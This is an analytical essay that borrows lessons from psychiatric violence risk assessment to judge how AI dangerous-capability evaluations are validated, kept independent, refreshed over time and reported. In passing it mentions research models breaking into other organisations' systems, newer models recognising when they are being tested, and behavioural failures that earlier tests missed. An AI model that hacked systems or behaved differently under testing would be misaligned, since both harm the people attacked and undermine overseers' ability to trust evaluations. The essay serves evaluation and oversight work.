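*Selecting a risk assessment tool to use in practice* (Fazel and Wolf, 2018) offers ten questions for choosing among psychiatry's more than 200 tools for predicting violence and reoffending. The most important is whether anyone has validated the tool externally, on people whose data weren't used to build it. Tools tend to perform best on the sample they were built from, partly because their designers can mistake coincidences for patterns. For example, researchers who test hundreds of variables may find, by chance, that people born on a Friday commit more crime.

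A tool built on one random half of a group and tested on the other half has not been externally validated, because the halves are too alike. Similarly, a developer who writes eighty hacking tasks and holds back forty has not shown that the test works on anyone else's tasks. For an external check, a second team could write its own tasks for the same skill without seeing the originals, then compare which models are cleared and flagged under each set.

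Fazel and Wolf also want every tool to report calibration. They have some stake in which standards the field adopts, because they helped develop FoVOx, the only tool with a calibration check among the studies that Ogonah and colleagues reviewed. Still, the questions are sensible, and most apply to capability tests with little change. The table applies them to the laboratory trial.

| Question, adapted from Fazel and Wolf | The laboratory trial |
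|---|---|
| Does the result hold for new cases? | Not shown. SecureBio and RAND reanalysed it, but with the same participants. |
| Are they the cases that matter? | Partly. It tested beginners with 2025 models, not trained biologists or newer models. |
| Is the method sound? | Mostly. It had random groups and judges who didn't know who had used AI, but only nine successes. Fazel and Wolf recommend at least 100 outcomes. |
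| Does it report accuracy and calibration? | Partly. It had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Forecasters expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, and 5.2% did. |
| Is it useful and practical? | The outcome was clear, but the trial took more than a year and cost $1.9 million. |
| Did the researchers follow a protocol? | Yes for the main comparison, but not for the later analysis that suggested a small benefit. |
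| How did they choose what to measure? | They chose three tasks that together model making a virus. |
| How did they weight the parts? | All or nothing. Completing two tasks counted the same as completing none. |
| How did they choose the other settings? | They allowed eight weeks. A difference might have appeared later. |
| Is the result stable within the same data? | Not entirely. The AI group's success rate in the DNA task was 21% or 41%, depending on whom one counts. |

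The trial does well on method but doesn't answer the question that Fazel and Wolf put first. Its 36% chance of detecting a doubling is in effect its sensitivity to an effect of that size, which would be poor for a medical test. The forecasts were too high, which is safer than being too low, but one trial can't show whether the forecasters are usually well calibrated. Evaluators could find out by publishing a probability with each negative result, such as a 5% chance that another team will get the model over the threshold within six months, and later counting how often the predicted events happened.

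### Who does the testing?

Many violence risk assessment tools have had few independent checks. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* found 36 validation studies, 27 of them independent. But the independent studies covered only about 178,000 of the 598,000 people studied, and the only validation of ORAS and OASys came from their developers. OASys is the standard assessment in England and Wales for people sentenced to more than a year.

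Designers tend to get better results from their tests than outsiders do. *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?* (Singh, Grann and Fazel, 2013) compared 12 samples from studies in which a tool's designer was an author with 92 samples from independent studies. The diagnostic odds ratio (the odds that a tool flags an offender divided by the odds that it flags a non-offender) was 6.22 in the designers' studies and 3.08 in the independent ones. None of the 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator among the authors disclosed this as a conflict of interest.

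An earlier review had found no such effect, but its authors had designed two of the tools. Designers may also get better results for legitimate reasons, such as training their assessors more carefully. A hospital whose staff have had ordinary training might then not get the same results.

The 2012 review by Fazel and colleagues found a pooled specificity of 36%. At that specificity, the designers' odds ratio of 6.22 corresponds to a sensitivity of 92%, and the outsiders' odds ratio of 3.08 corresponds to 85%. The likelihood ratio of a "low risk" rating would be 0.23 by the designers' figures and 0.43 by the outsiders'. Someone who relied on the designers' figures would think that the tool missed 8% of offenders when it actually missed 15%.

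Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, tested whether the person who hires an assessor affects the result. They trained 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to use two tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99. Three weeks later, 108 of them came back to score sex offenders' files for $100 a file. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, a retired lawyer spoke to the experts for 15 minutes, posing as a prosecution lawyer with half of them and a defence lawyer with the other half. Everyone then scored the same three main files, and only four experts guessed that it was an experiment.

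The prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts did. A score of 30 or more usually marks someone as a psychopath. When the researchers paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, the prosecution's score was more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large less than 3% of the time. The largest effect in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations, which puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence's experts if scores follow a bell curve.

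The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed a bias. The experiment also had no neutral group, so it can't show which side was further from the truth. But it does show that a brief talk can shift the scores, even when both sides pay the same and no one's fee depends on the result. In real cases, experts can also choose whom to work for. Neal (2016) surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases and found 18 who would accept work from the defence but not from the prosecution. These 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly, on average, than those who would work for anyone.

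The effect was smaller on the Static-99, and a capture-the-flag task leaves even less room for bias in the scoring. But the tester also decides when to stop improving the scaffold and which failures are spurious. A developer that wants to release its model is then in much the same position as an expert working for the defence. In the earlier example, the model tested on forty tasks scored 12, 18 or 21 depending on how the developer treated nine failures.

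### The terms for outside evaluators in 2026

OpenAI says it uses outside assessors partly to protect against "self-confirmation". But these assessors often have limited access to models, limited information and little time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term.

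Developers can also influence what evaluators publish. METR (2025) assessed how OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model, and reported that OpenAI had reviewed the text before publication. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking companies to let independent evaluators work inside them. The signatories want these evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company and no payment that depends on their findings. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised evaluators "employee-like access".

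In November, OpenAI named its first four groups of assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The published terms are a mixture of freedoms and restrictions:

- Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week project without payment from OpenAI. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.
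- Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes further terms. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

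Critics told NPR that the evaluators' access fell well short of what Altman had promised, since evaluators can talk freely only to approved employees and can't read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not "employee-like".

The right to report what OpenAI refused may be the most valuable of these terms, because it lets readers judge how much the evaluators could have missed. But the first assessments mainly cover how models behave and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect misbehaviour, and they won't directly check a finding that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

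Rules about money can't remove every pressure on evaluators. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the AI Evaluator Forum's detailed standard for overlooking recent jobs at AI companies and pending job offers. Evaluators may also worry that they will lose access to the next model if they write a harsh report. Bak-Coleman illustrates this with an invented story, which shows that the incentive exists but not how often evaluators give in to it. Murrie and colleagues' experiment suggests that the incentive could influence even evaluators who are trying to be fair.

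An Illinois law will require large AI developers to commission independent audits of their compliance from January 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Because the developers will commission the audits, the auditors may feel some of the same allegiance as experts hired by one side. A regulator could reduce this allegiance by assigning auditors at random. Another remedy is to have people classify a model's failures without knowing who made the model or which answer the client wants. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google DeepMind is trying a form of blinding, which uses cryptographically secure environments to build trust in tests of proprietary models.

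### Going back over old negative results

AI doesn't seem to have an equivalent of the follow-up studies of cleared patients, which count how many of a large set of past negative results were wrong. There are only scattered cases, such as the Naptime project, which overturned GPT-4 Turbo's low score by using a better scaffold. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi rechecked published negative findings, but they examined whether the evaluators had run enough trials, not whether the models had the ability.

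OpenAI did something close to a follow-up in July 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures and later restored limited access. These were failures of behaviour, so they don't show that a capability test was wrong, but the same method would work for capabilities.

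Outsiders can't easily show that a test of a closed model catches what it looks for. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had broken into other organisations' systems, but Holz points out in *Who checks what AI can do?* that nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified the break-ins. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because it arose earlier in development. Apollo was hoping to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument.

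Older models with public weights are easier to study, because anyone can still run and retrain them. A retrospective study could work like this:

1. List all the published results, negative and positive, for a set of open models from 2023 and 2024. Record each threshold, and decide in advance what would overturn a result.
2. Give the models to a new team that doesn't know the original results. Let it use current scaffolds, larger token budgets and fine-tuning.
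3. Limit web searches to pages that existed when the model came out, so that it can't find solutions published since.
4. Count how many models reach the original threshold, and record which improvement made the difference.

Most models from those years were probably too weak to be dangerous, so the study would have to test for milder abilities, such as solving a particular class of hacking task. Suppose the original testers had flagged 25 models and cleared 60, and the new team found the ability in 20 of the 25 and 9 of the 60. The original test would have caught 20 of 29 capable models, a sensitivity of 69%, and cleared 51 of 56 incapable ones, a specificity of 91%. Its negative result would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.34.

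The true sensitivity could be lower, because the new team might also miss some capable models, just as arrest records miss some violent patients. The estimate might also be too high for today's models, which recognise tests more often than earlier models did. On the other hand, some of the nine might have needed tools that nobody could have built when the model came out. The study should count those separately, since they don't show that the original testers did poor work.

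## How long does a negative result stay valid?

A developer can test a model carefully and correctly conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability, but that conclusion may no longer hold six months later. Users may have found better ways to get results from the model, or the developer may have replaced it with a stronger version under the same name. Clinicians who assess patients' risk of violence have a similar problem, because a patient they cleared in March may have stopped taking medication by June.

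*Violence Risk Assessment* (Douglas and Skeem, 2005) uses two terms for this. A person's risk status is how likely they are to be violent compared with other people, and it rests largely on facts that can't change, such as a history of violence. Their risk state is how likely they are to be violent at a given time, and it also depends on things that can change, such as drinking or having a weapon to hand. Researchers had designed most tools for single decisions, such as whether to release someone, so the tools mainly measured status. Such tools are of limited use to a clinician who already knows that a patient is high-risk and needs to know whether the risk has risen since last month.

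How often a clinician should reassess someone depends on how fast that person's risk factors can change. A trait such as impulsivity changes gradually, if at all, while drug use can change within a day. Douglas and Skeem note that a clinician who checks less often than the important factors change will miss some of the rises and falls in risk. In 2005 there were hardly any data on how fast those factors change.

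The clinician also has to monitor the right factor. If a man drinks with friends who get into fights, the friends may be causing his violence, and his drinking may only be a sign that he is with them. He would then be just as dangerous after he stopped drinking, and a clinician who monitored only the drinking would wrongly conclude that the risk had fallen.

### Does reassessing people help?

Reassessing people usually improves predictions of whether they will reoffend. Lloyd, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *Reassessment Improves Prediction of Criminal Recidivism*, studied 3,421 people in New Zealand and found that more recent assessments predicted reoffending better than older ones. The same was true among 966 high-risk men on parole there, and the gain was largest for a scale of fast-changing factors. *Dynamic Risk Scales Decay Over Time*, from Canada's public safety department, lists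 six studies in which reassessment improved prediction, including the one by Lloyd and colleagues, and one in which it did not.

The gain from reassessing probably depends on how much people change between assessments. Rieger, Perley-Robertson and Serin (2024), in *Examining Trajectories of Change on the Dynamic Risk Assessment for Offender Re-Entry*, looked at 33,965 assessments of 4,736 adults under supervision in Iowa, or about seven each. The scores changed only slightly over time, and a new score almost the same as the old one can't add much.

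*Dynamic Prediction of Reoffending in Individuals Given Community Sentences* introduces a monitoring tool called OxMore and recommends reviewing substance use and emotional instability often, and employment less often. It also criticises existing tools for ignoring sudden events. Someone who loses their home, enters a psychiatric hospital or is the victim of a violent crime may become more likely to reoffend, temporarily or permanently, and a fixed review schedule could miss this for months.

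People can also become safer over time. Karl Hanson and other researchers have studied "risk decay", the fall in risk as someone goes for years without offending. Some of this fall can occur even if nobody changes. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 discharged patients have a 30% chance of violence each year and the other 800 have a 2% chance. In the first year, 7.6% of the group will be violent. Among those who have gone five years without violence, only 3.2% will be violent in the sixth year, because most of the higher-risk patients will already have been violent. An old assessment can therefore overstate or understate the current risk.

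Years without a known incident are less reassuring for an AI model because some misuse goes unnoticed and people keep finding ways to make the model more capable.

### Ageing in use and inherited clearance

A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same unless someone trains it further, but users can do more with them over time as they build better scaffolds, connect new tools and, if they have access, train the model on new material. AISI notes that computing budgets that were once too expensive will become affordable as the price per token falls. Using twenty times the usual budget raised the best models' hacking horizon from about 2 hours to about 14, a gain of 2.8 doublings. If prices fell twentyfold, an attacker could get the same gain without spending more.

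This kind of ageing nearly always increases what people can do with the model, because they can still use the old scaffold when a better one appears. But the danger can fall if the targets improve. Defenders can also use AI to find and fix flaws, so a model that could break into most company networks this year might fail against the same networks next year.

A negative result can also be out of date when a developer applies it to a new version of the model on the grounds that little has changed. Claude Mythos Preview shows this risk, because the version that first solved Cooling Tower was a newer checkpoint, or saved version, than the one AISI had tested before the model's release. The newer checkpoint also completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can noticeably change AISI's estimate of what the best models can do.

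Bigger changes can come almost as quickly. GPT-6 Astra completed the Zero Energy range, which GPT-5.6 Sol did not. Zero Energy has stronger defences than The Last Ones and, according to AISI, no deliberately planted way in. A negative result for Sol in July 2026 would have been badly misleading about Astra, which OpenAI had rated Critical by September.

AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite. A developer therefore can't infer how good a new version is at one dangerous skill from its average score.

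### How many days does a safety margin buy?

If ability grows at a steady rate, a developer can estimate how long it will take successive models to use up a safety margin:

days = log₂(dangerous level / measured level) × days per doubling

Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 8 hours, and its current model can reliably complete only those that take an expert 2 hours. The margin is log₂(8/2), or two doublings.

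Estimates of how fast ability doubles vary. AISI's estimate for hacking had fallen from 8 months to 4.7 by February 2026. Lyptus Research estimates 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculates from METR's data that ability on software tasks doubles every 4.2 months.

AISI's later study of larger token budgets found faster growth. According to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can do*, hacking ability doubled every 67 to 91 days when models had 2.5 million tokens per task, and every 40 to 50 days when they had 50 million. AISI itself reports that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper with the larger budget, which roughly agrees.

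| Estimate | Days per doubling | How long a two-doubling margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking, November 2025 | about 240 | about 490 days |
| Hacking, Lyptus Research, since 2024 | about 170 | about 350 days |
| Hacking, February 2026 | about 140 | about 290 days |
| Software, since late 2024 | about 130 | about 260 days |
| Hacking, later study, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 | 134 to 182 days |
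| Hacking, later study, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 | 80 to 100 days |

A developer who relied on the November 2025 estimate would have expected the margin to last 16 months, but it would last about three months under the fastest estimate.

None of these figures is precise. As AISI described it in May 2026, its hacking suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. AISI had timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. It also had few models to fit a trend to, though leaving out any one of them kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then solved nearly all the longest tasks, so the suite could not measure the two models well. AISI said it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

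A model's time horizon is less certain than the rate at which time horizons are growing. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's software data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between one person's speed and another's would shift every model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, which is about 1.2 doublings and more than half of the margin in the example. The human times are especially uncertain for the longest tasks, because METR (2026) had measured them for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

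Some doublings of task length also add much less difficulty than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as those taking 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. One modest improvement could therefore close a margin from 5 to 20 minutes, while a margin from 2 to 8 hours should take more improvement to close.

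Past rates of progress may not continue. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

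Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such trends greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If Naam is right, a margin against automated AI research may last longer than the table suggests. The objection seems weaker for hacking, where success is often as clear as it is in a benchmark, but AISI's hacking tasks are still tidier than a real attack on a defended company.

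### When the tests trail the model

These calculations assume that the developer knows the model's true level at the start. In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) describe mathematically how tests can fall behind models' abilities. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity and define sensitivity at each level as the rate at which the tests detect ability at that level, which is different from the share of dangerous models that a test flags. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level at which any test detects ability. Since a model always fails tests above its true level, the estimate can be too low but never too high.

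If the sensitivity is the same at every level, the chance that the tests detect that a model has passed a given level is

1 − e^(−sensitivity × distance past that level)

The table applies this to an alarm, measuring distance in doublings. The sensitivities are invented.

| Doublings past the alarm | Chance the alarm sounds, sensitivity 1 | Chance the alarm sounds, sensitivity 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
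| 0.5 | 39% | 12% |
| 1 | 63% | 22% |
| 2 | 86% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 63% |

If the developer sets the alarm two doublings below the dangerous level, a model that has just become dangerous will set it off 86% of the time with the more sensitive tests and 39% of the time with the less sensitive ones. On average, the more sensitive tests give an estimate one doubling below the truth, and the less sensitive ones give an estimate about four doublings below it. At 67 to 91 days per doubling, an estimate of the developer's best model that is one doubling too low is already more than two months out of date on the day of the test.

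Sensitivity is probably lowest at the top of the scale, because evaluators have few tasks there. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a developer's longest task takes an expert 12 hours and the dangerous level is 24 hours, the evaluation has zero sensitivity above 12 hours, so it cannot detect a dangerous model, however capable the model becomes.

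Testing also takes time. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and it doesn't measure every model. In 2026 it listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the recent models it had not published an estimate for.

Bova and colleagues found in simulations that uncertainty about how AI will progress and competition between developers made the tests fall further behind. They recommend splitting the money for new tests between tests near the current frontier and tests for much more severe dangers. Tests near the frontier keep the estimate up to date, and tests for more severe dangers limit how far a model can pass a threshold unnoticed.

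The single scale simplifies considerably, since AI systems can be strong in one kind of hacking and weak in another. Bova and colleagues also accept that real sensitivities will usually be hard to measure. The model is more useful for showing where delays come from than for predicting how long they will be.

### What sets off a new test

Developers' published rules have tied retesting to the calendar, computing power and changes in the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed. Effective compute counts efficiency gains as if they were extra hardware. The policy also required an assessment once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective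 compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework relies more on changes in models and in access to them. It covers each new frontier model the company plans to release, updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability, and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it or publishing its weights.

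The EU's code of practice, also from 2025, requires updates both after certain changes and at regular intervals. A company that has signed it must update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Further training, new tools or better elicitation methods could each be such a reason. The company must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

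Each trigger can miss a new dangerous ability. Computing power resembles the drinking in Douglas and Skeem's example, because it usually accompanies a rise in ability but isn't the ability itself. A later checkpoint may gain a dangerous skill from a small amount of well-chosen training that falls far short of a fourfold increase in computing power. Waiting for an unexpectedly large gain works only if the company runs a less demanding test often enough to notice one.

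Retesting on a fixed schedule catches improvements that outsiders make, such as a new scaffold, but the interval has to match the pace of improvement. Six months covers two doublings if each takes 91 days, and about four and a half if each takes 40. Those rates come from successive models, so they are better evidence of how long a negative result can be carried over to newer models than of how fast an unchanged model gains ability in use.

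### Setting an expiry date

A negative result could carry an expiry date that depends on the margin, the uncertainty in measuring it, the speed of progress and the time needed to respond:

days valid = (margin − measurement error) × days per doubling − days needed to retest

The margin and the error are both measured in doublings. In the example, the margin is two doublings, and ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 suggests allowing 1.2 for error, which leaves 0.8. If retesting takes 14 days, subtracting that time leaves the result valid for about 59 days at the slowest rate in AISI's later study (91 days per doubling) and about 18 days at the fastest (40 days per doubling). A developer that also needs time to build safeguards would have to subtract that too, and might have no time left.

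A larger margin extends validity more than proportionally, because the allowance for error and the time for retesting stay the same. With a margin of four doublings, the result would be valid for about 98 to 241 days, four to five times as long. The developer should use the fastest credible rate, since an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missed danger.

If the model hasn't changed, how long a negative result stays valid depends on how fast people learn to get more out of the model, and little evidence has been published on that. A developer could measure it by rerunning the same test on the same model every three months, using the best scaffold then available and the largest budget a typical attacker could afford. If the model solved 12 of the 40 hacking tasks in January, 13 in April and 15 in July, the developer would have good reason to test again well before October, because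 the model would be one task short of the alarm threshold of 16.

Some events should end the result's validity at once, including further training, access to new tools, permission for customers to train the model, and the publication of a scaffold that greatly raises the scores of similar models. The result should apply to a new version only if a quick test of the dangerous skill itself, not just of general ability, shows little change. Even if a full retest is negative again, it may be less reassuring than the first result, because the prior probability that the model has the skill has risen in the meantime.

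An expiry date is only useful if the developer can act on it. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it when the result lapses, but it can't recall weights it has published. Before publishing them, it would need a margin large enough to cover every improvement users might make for as long as the model remains worth using.

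## How should a negative result be reported to those who act on it?

An expiry date helps only if the people who act on a negative result know about it. Officials and executives who decide on a release rarely run the tests themselves, and instead read a page or a sentence about them. Judges and hospital boards rely on risk assessors in the same way. According to *Communicating violence risk*, a study of judges' decisions about detaining people in hospital, researchers recognised in the 1990s that even the most accurate assessment can't help a court if the assessor explains it badly.

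### How wording changes decisions

Clinicians' estimates of risk depend partly on the response scale they are given. Slovic and Monahan (1995), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found that people's judgements of how likely a patient was to be violent varied strongly with the scale, and then found the same with forensic clinicians. They concluded that people don't hold a consistent numerical probability in mind.

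In a larger study, *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) sent questionnaires with summaries of real cases to all 1,487 members of the American Academy of Psychiatry and Law, and 409 replied. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital, and whether the risk was high, medium or low. Clinicians gave lower estimates when their scale had finer divisions among the small probabilities. Neither teaching them how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies ("10 out of 100") instead of probabilities ("10%") removed the effect.

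The choice between frequencies and probabilities also had its own effect. Clinicians gave lower estimates on average when they answered in frequencies, yet they regarded a patient rated "10 out of 100" as more dangerous than one rated "10%". When the researchers supplied the number, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a patient if they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of being violent, while 41% refused if they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent. Slovic and colleagues think that frequencies call up more frightening images, presumably because "20 out of 100" makes the reader picture twenty violent people.

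Stating the chance that nothing will happen has the opposite effect. Scurich and John (2011), in *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, found that people generally chose to detain someone described as having a 26% probability of violence but to release someone described as having a 74% probability of no violence, although the two mean the same thing. A company that wants to release a model would naturally choose the second wording and call the model "98% likely to be safe".

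Leaving out the number can also mislead people. In *Communicating violence risk during testimony*, 155 people who had served on criminal juries read about a hypothetical defendant, and they severely overestimated the risk when they got a category without a number. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* reports that professionals vary widely in what they take "high risk" to mean, and that many people misunderstand statistics as well.

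In *Violent Storms and Violent People* (1996), John Monahan and Henry Steadman suggested that clinicians learn from weather forecasters. Forecasters give a percentage chance of rain, but for rare, severe events such as tornadoes they issue a "watch" or a "warning", which people associate with particular precautions. OpenAI's High and Critical ratings resemble storm warnings in that each requires certain safeguards. The comparison is weaker for percentages. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, so they can learn how often it rains when they say "30%", but AI testers rarely find out whether a model they cleared was dangerous.

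A number also needs a stated group and period. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who write medical decision aids, advises against "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%" because it doesn't specify whose chance it is. It recommends "Every year 10% of those with pre-diabetes will develop diabetes". A statement that a model has "a 1% success rate" is just as unclear, because it could mean 1% of attempts, 1% of tasks or 1% of users.

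There is little evidence on the effect of wording. *Communicating violence risk* counted only four earlier experiments, and their participants weren't people who approve AI models. But an evaluator can, with little effort, give the chance of danger, the chance of safety and the frequency together, so that the reader's reaction doesn't depend on a single format. When the number comes from a survey of experts, the evaluator can also publish the scale they used, because experts choosing from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on couldn't have answered 2%.

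### "Ruled out", "could not rule out" and "no evidence of"

AI developers more often use phrases than numbers. Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 100 different hacking tasks and fails them all. Each of these sentences is then true:

- There is no evidence that the model can do tasks of this kind.
- The test could not rule out a success rate of 1%.
- The test ruled out a success rate above 3%, with 95% confidence.

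All three describe the same data, but the first sounds reassuring, the second worrying and the third scientific. Readers can learn how much the test could have missed only from the third.

"No evidence of" is the weakest of the three phrases, because it would be true even if nobody had run a test. A study can also be too small to detect anything but a huge effect, as RAND's 2023 study of attack planning was. Anyone who reports a negative result should also give the smallest effect the study had a good chance of finding.

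The phrase "could not rule out" puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons and against theft of the model. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold requiring these safeguards, but said it could no longer clearly rule this out, as it had been able to do for earlier models. In the same announcement, it ruled out the need for the next level of safeguards for Opus 4, and for a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, it ruled out the need for the safeguards applied to Opus 4.

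OpenAI used the same phrase, "could not rule out", about Astra in August 2026, and a month later concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The phrase doesn't indicate how likely that outcome was, because a developer might use it for a danger it considers 3% likely or 60% likely. The phrase is enough for a company whose rules require safeguards in either case, but a government deciding how urgently to warn power companies would want the probability.

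"Ruled out" is the strongest phrase for reporting a negative result and needs the most support. A report that uses it should state the success rate the test excluded, the level of confidence and the type of task. Without these details, a reader may take the phrase to mean the danger is impossible.

AISI worded one of its negative results more carefully. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that the model could not complete Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. AISI added that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at attacking such systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT parts of the network. A headline saying that Mythos Preview couldn't attack industrial machinery would have been misleading, because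 the test barely examined that skill.

AISI also disclosed that performance on its ranges was still improving at the 100-million-token limit. When a newer checkpoint solved Cooling Tower, the original statement remained accurate because its claim was so limited. The newer checkpoint's success illustrates why a report should identify the checkpoint as well as the model, though it doesn't show that the first checkpoint could have solved the range with more tokens. Epoch AI notes that some public tests of Mythos Preview used an early checkpoint that was weaker than the version Anthropic gave its partners.

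AISI spells out what a single task-length measurement means. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if the model runs in AISI's own set-up with 2.5 million tokens per task and the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite. The wording is clumsy, but each condition rules out a conclusion that the test can't support.

### What the evaluator should disclose

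In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting such conditions, developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological abilities, though they think extending it to hacking would be fairly easy. Its checklist has six parts: the threat the test concerns, how the evaluators built and scored the test, how they elicited the model's ability, how the model performed, what that performance was compared with, and how the developer interpreted the results.

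The standard addresses specific failings in how developers report results. Some report only the scores of models with safeguards switched on, which makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone got round the safeguards. Others change a published test without fully explaining how. McCaslin and colleagues mention that OpenAI turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one when testing its o3 model, to make it harder and more realistic. The change was reasonable, but a reader who compared the new score with published scores on the easier version would underestimate the model.

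Several items on the checklist bear directly on negative results. The table applies them to AISI's first report on Cooling Tower.

| What STREAM asks for | What AISI reported |
|---|---|
| Results that would rule the ability in or out | No rule, but an explanation of why this failure did not settle the matter |
| Exact version of the model | The model's name, without the checkpoint |
| Safeguards active during the test | Nothing |
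| Elicitation | A budget of 100 million tokens |
| Number of runs | Ten for The Last Ones, none given for Cooling Tower |
| Human comparison | An estimated 20 hours for The Last Ones, none for Cooling Tower |
| Predictions about near-term performance | Further gains likely with a larger budget |

AISI's report was a short public summary that referred readers to a paper for details of the ranges, so the details it left out don't show that the testing was poor. But someone who had only the summary couldn't tell how many times the model had failed Cooling Tower.

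STREAM also asks developers to say what would prove their conclusion wrong, whether they decided this before seeing the results, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether anyone involved disagreed. The last two would be especially useful to an official, because a negative result that three of five experts accepted after an afternoon's reading deserves less trust than one that all five accepted after a month.

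Some details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving these out of the public report, showing them to an independent body such as AISI, and publishing a statement from that body.

The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a developer that used ten easy tasks and a poor scaffold could still meet it by describing them fully. The checklist also doesn't require developers to state how many capable models the test would catch or when the result expires. A reader needs both to decide how much to trust the result.

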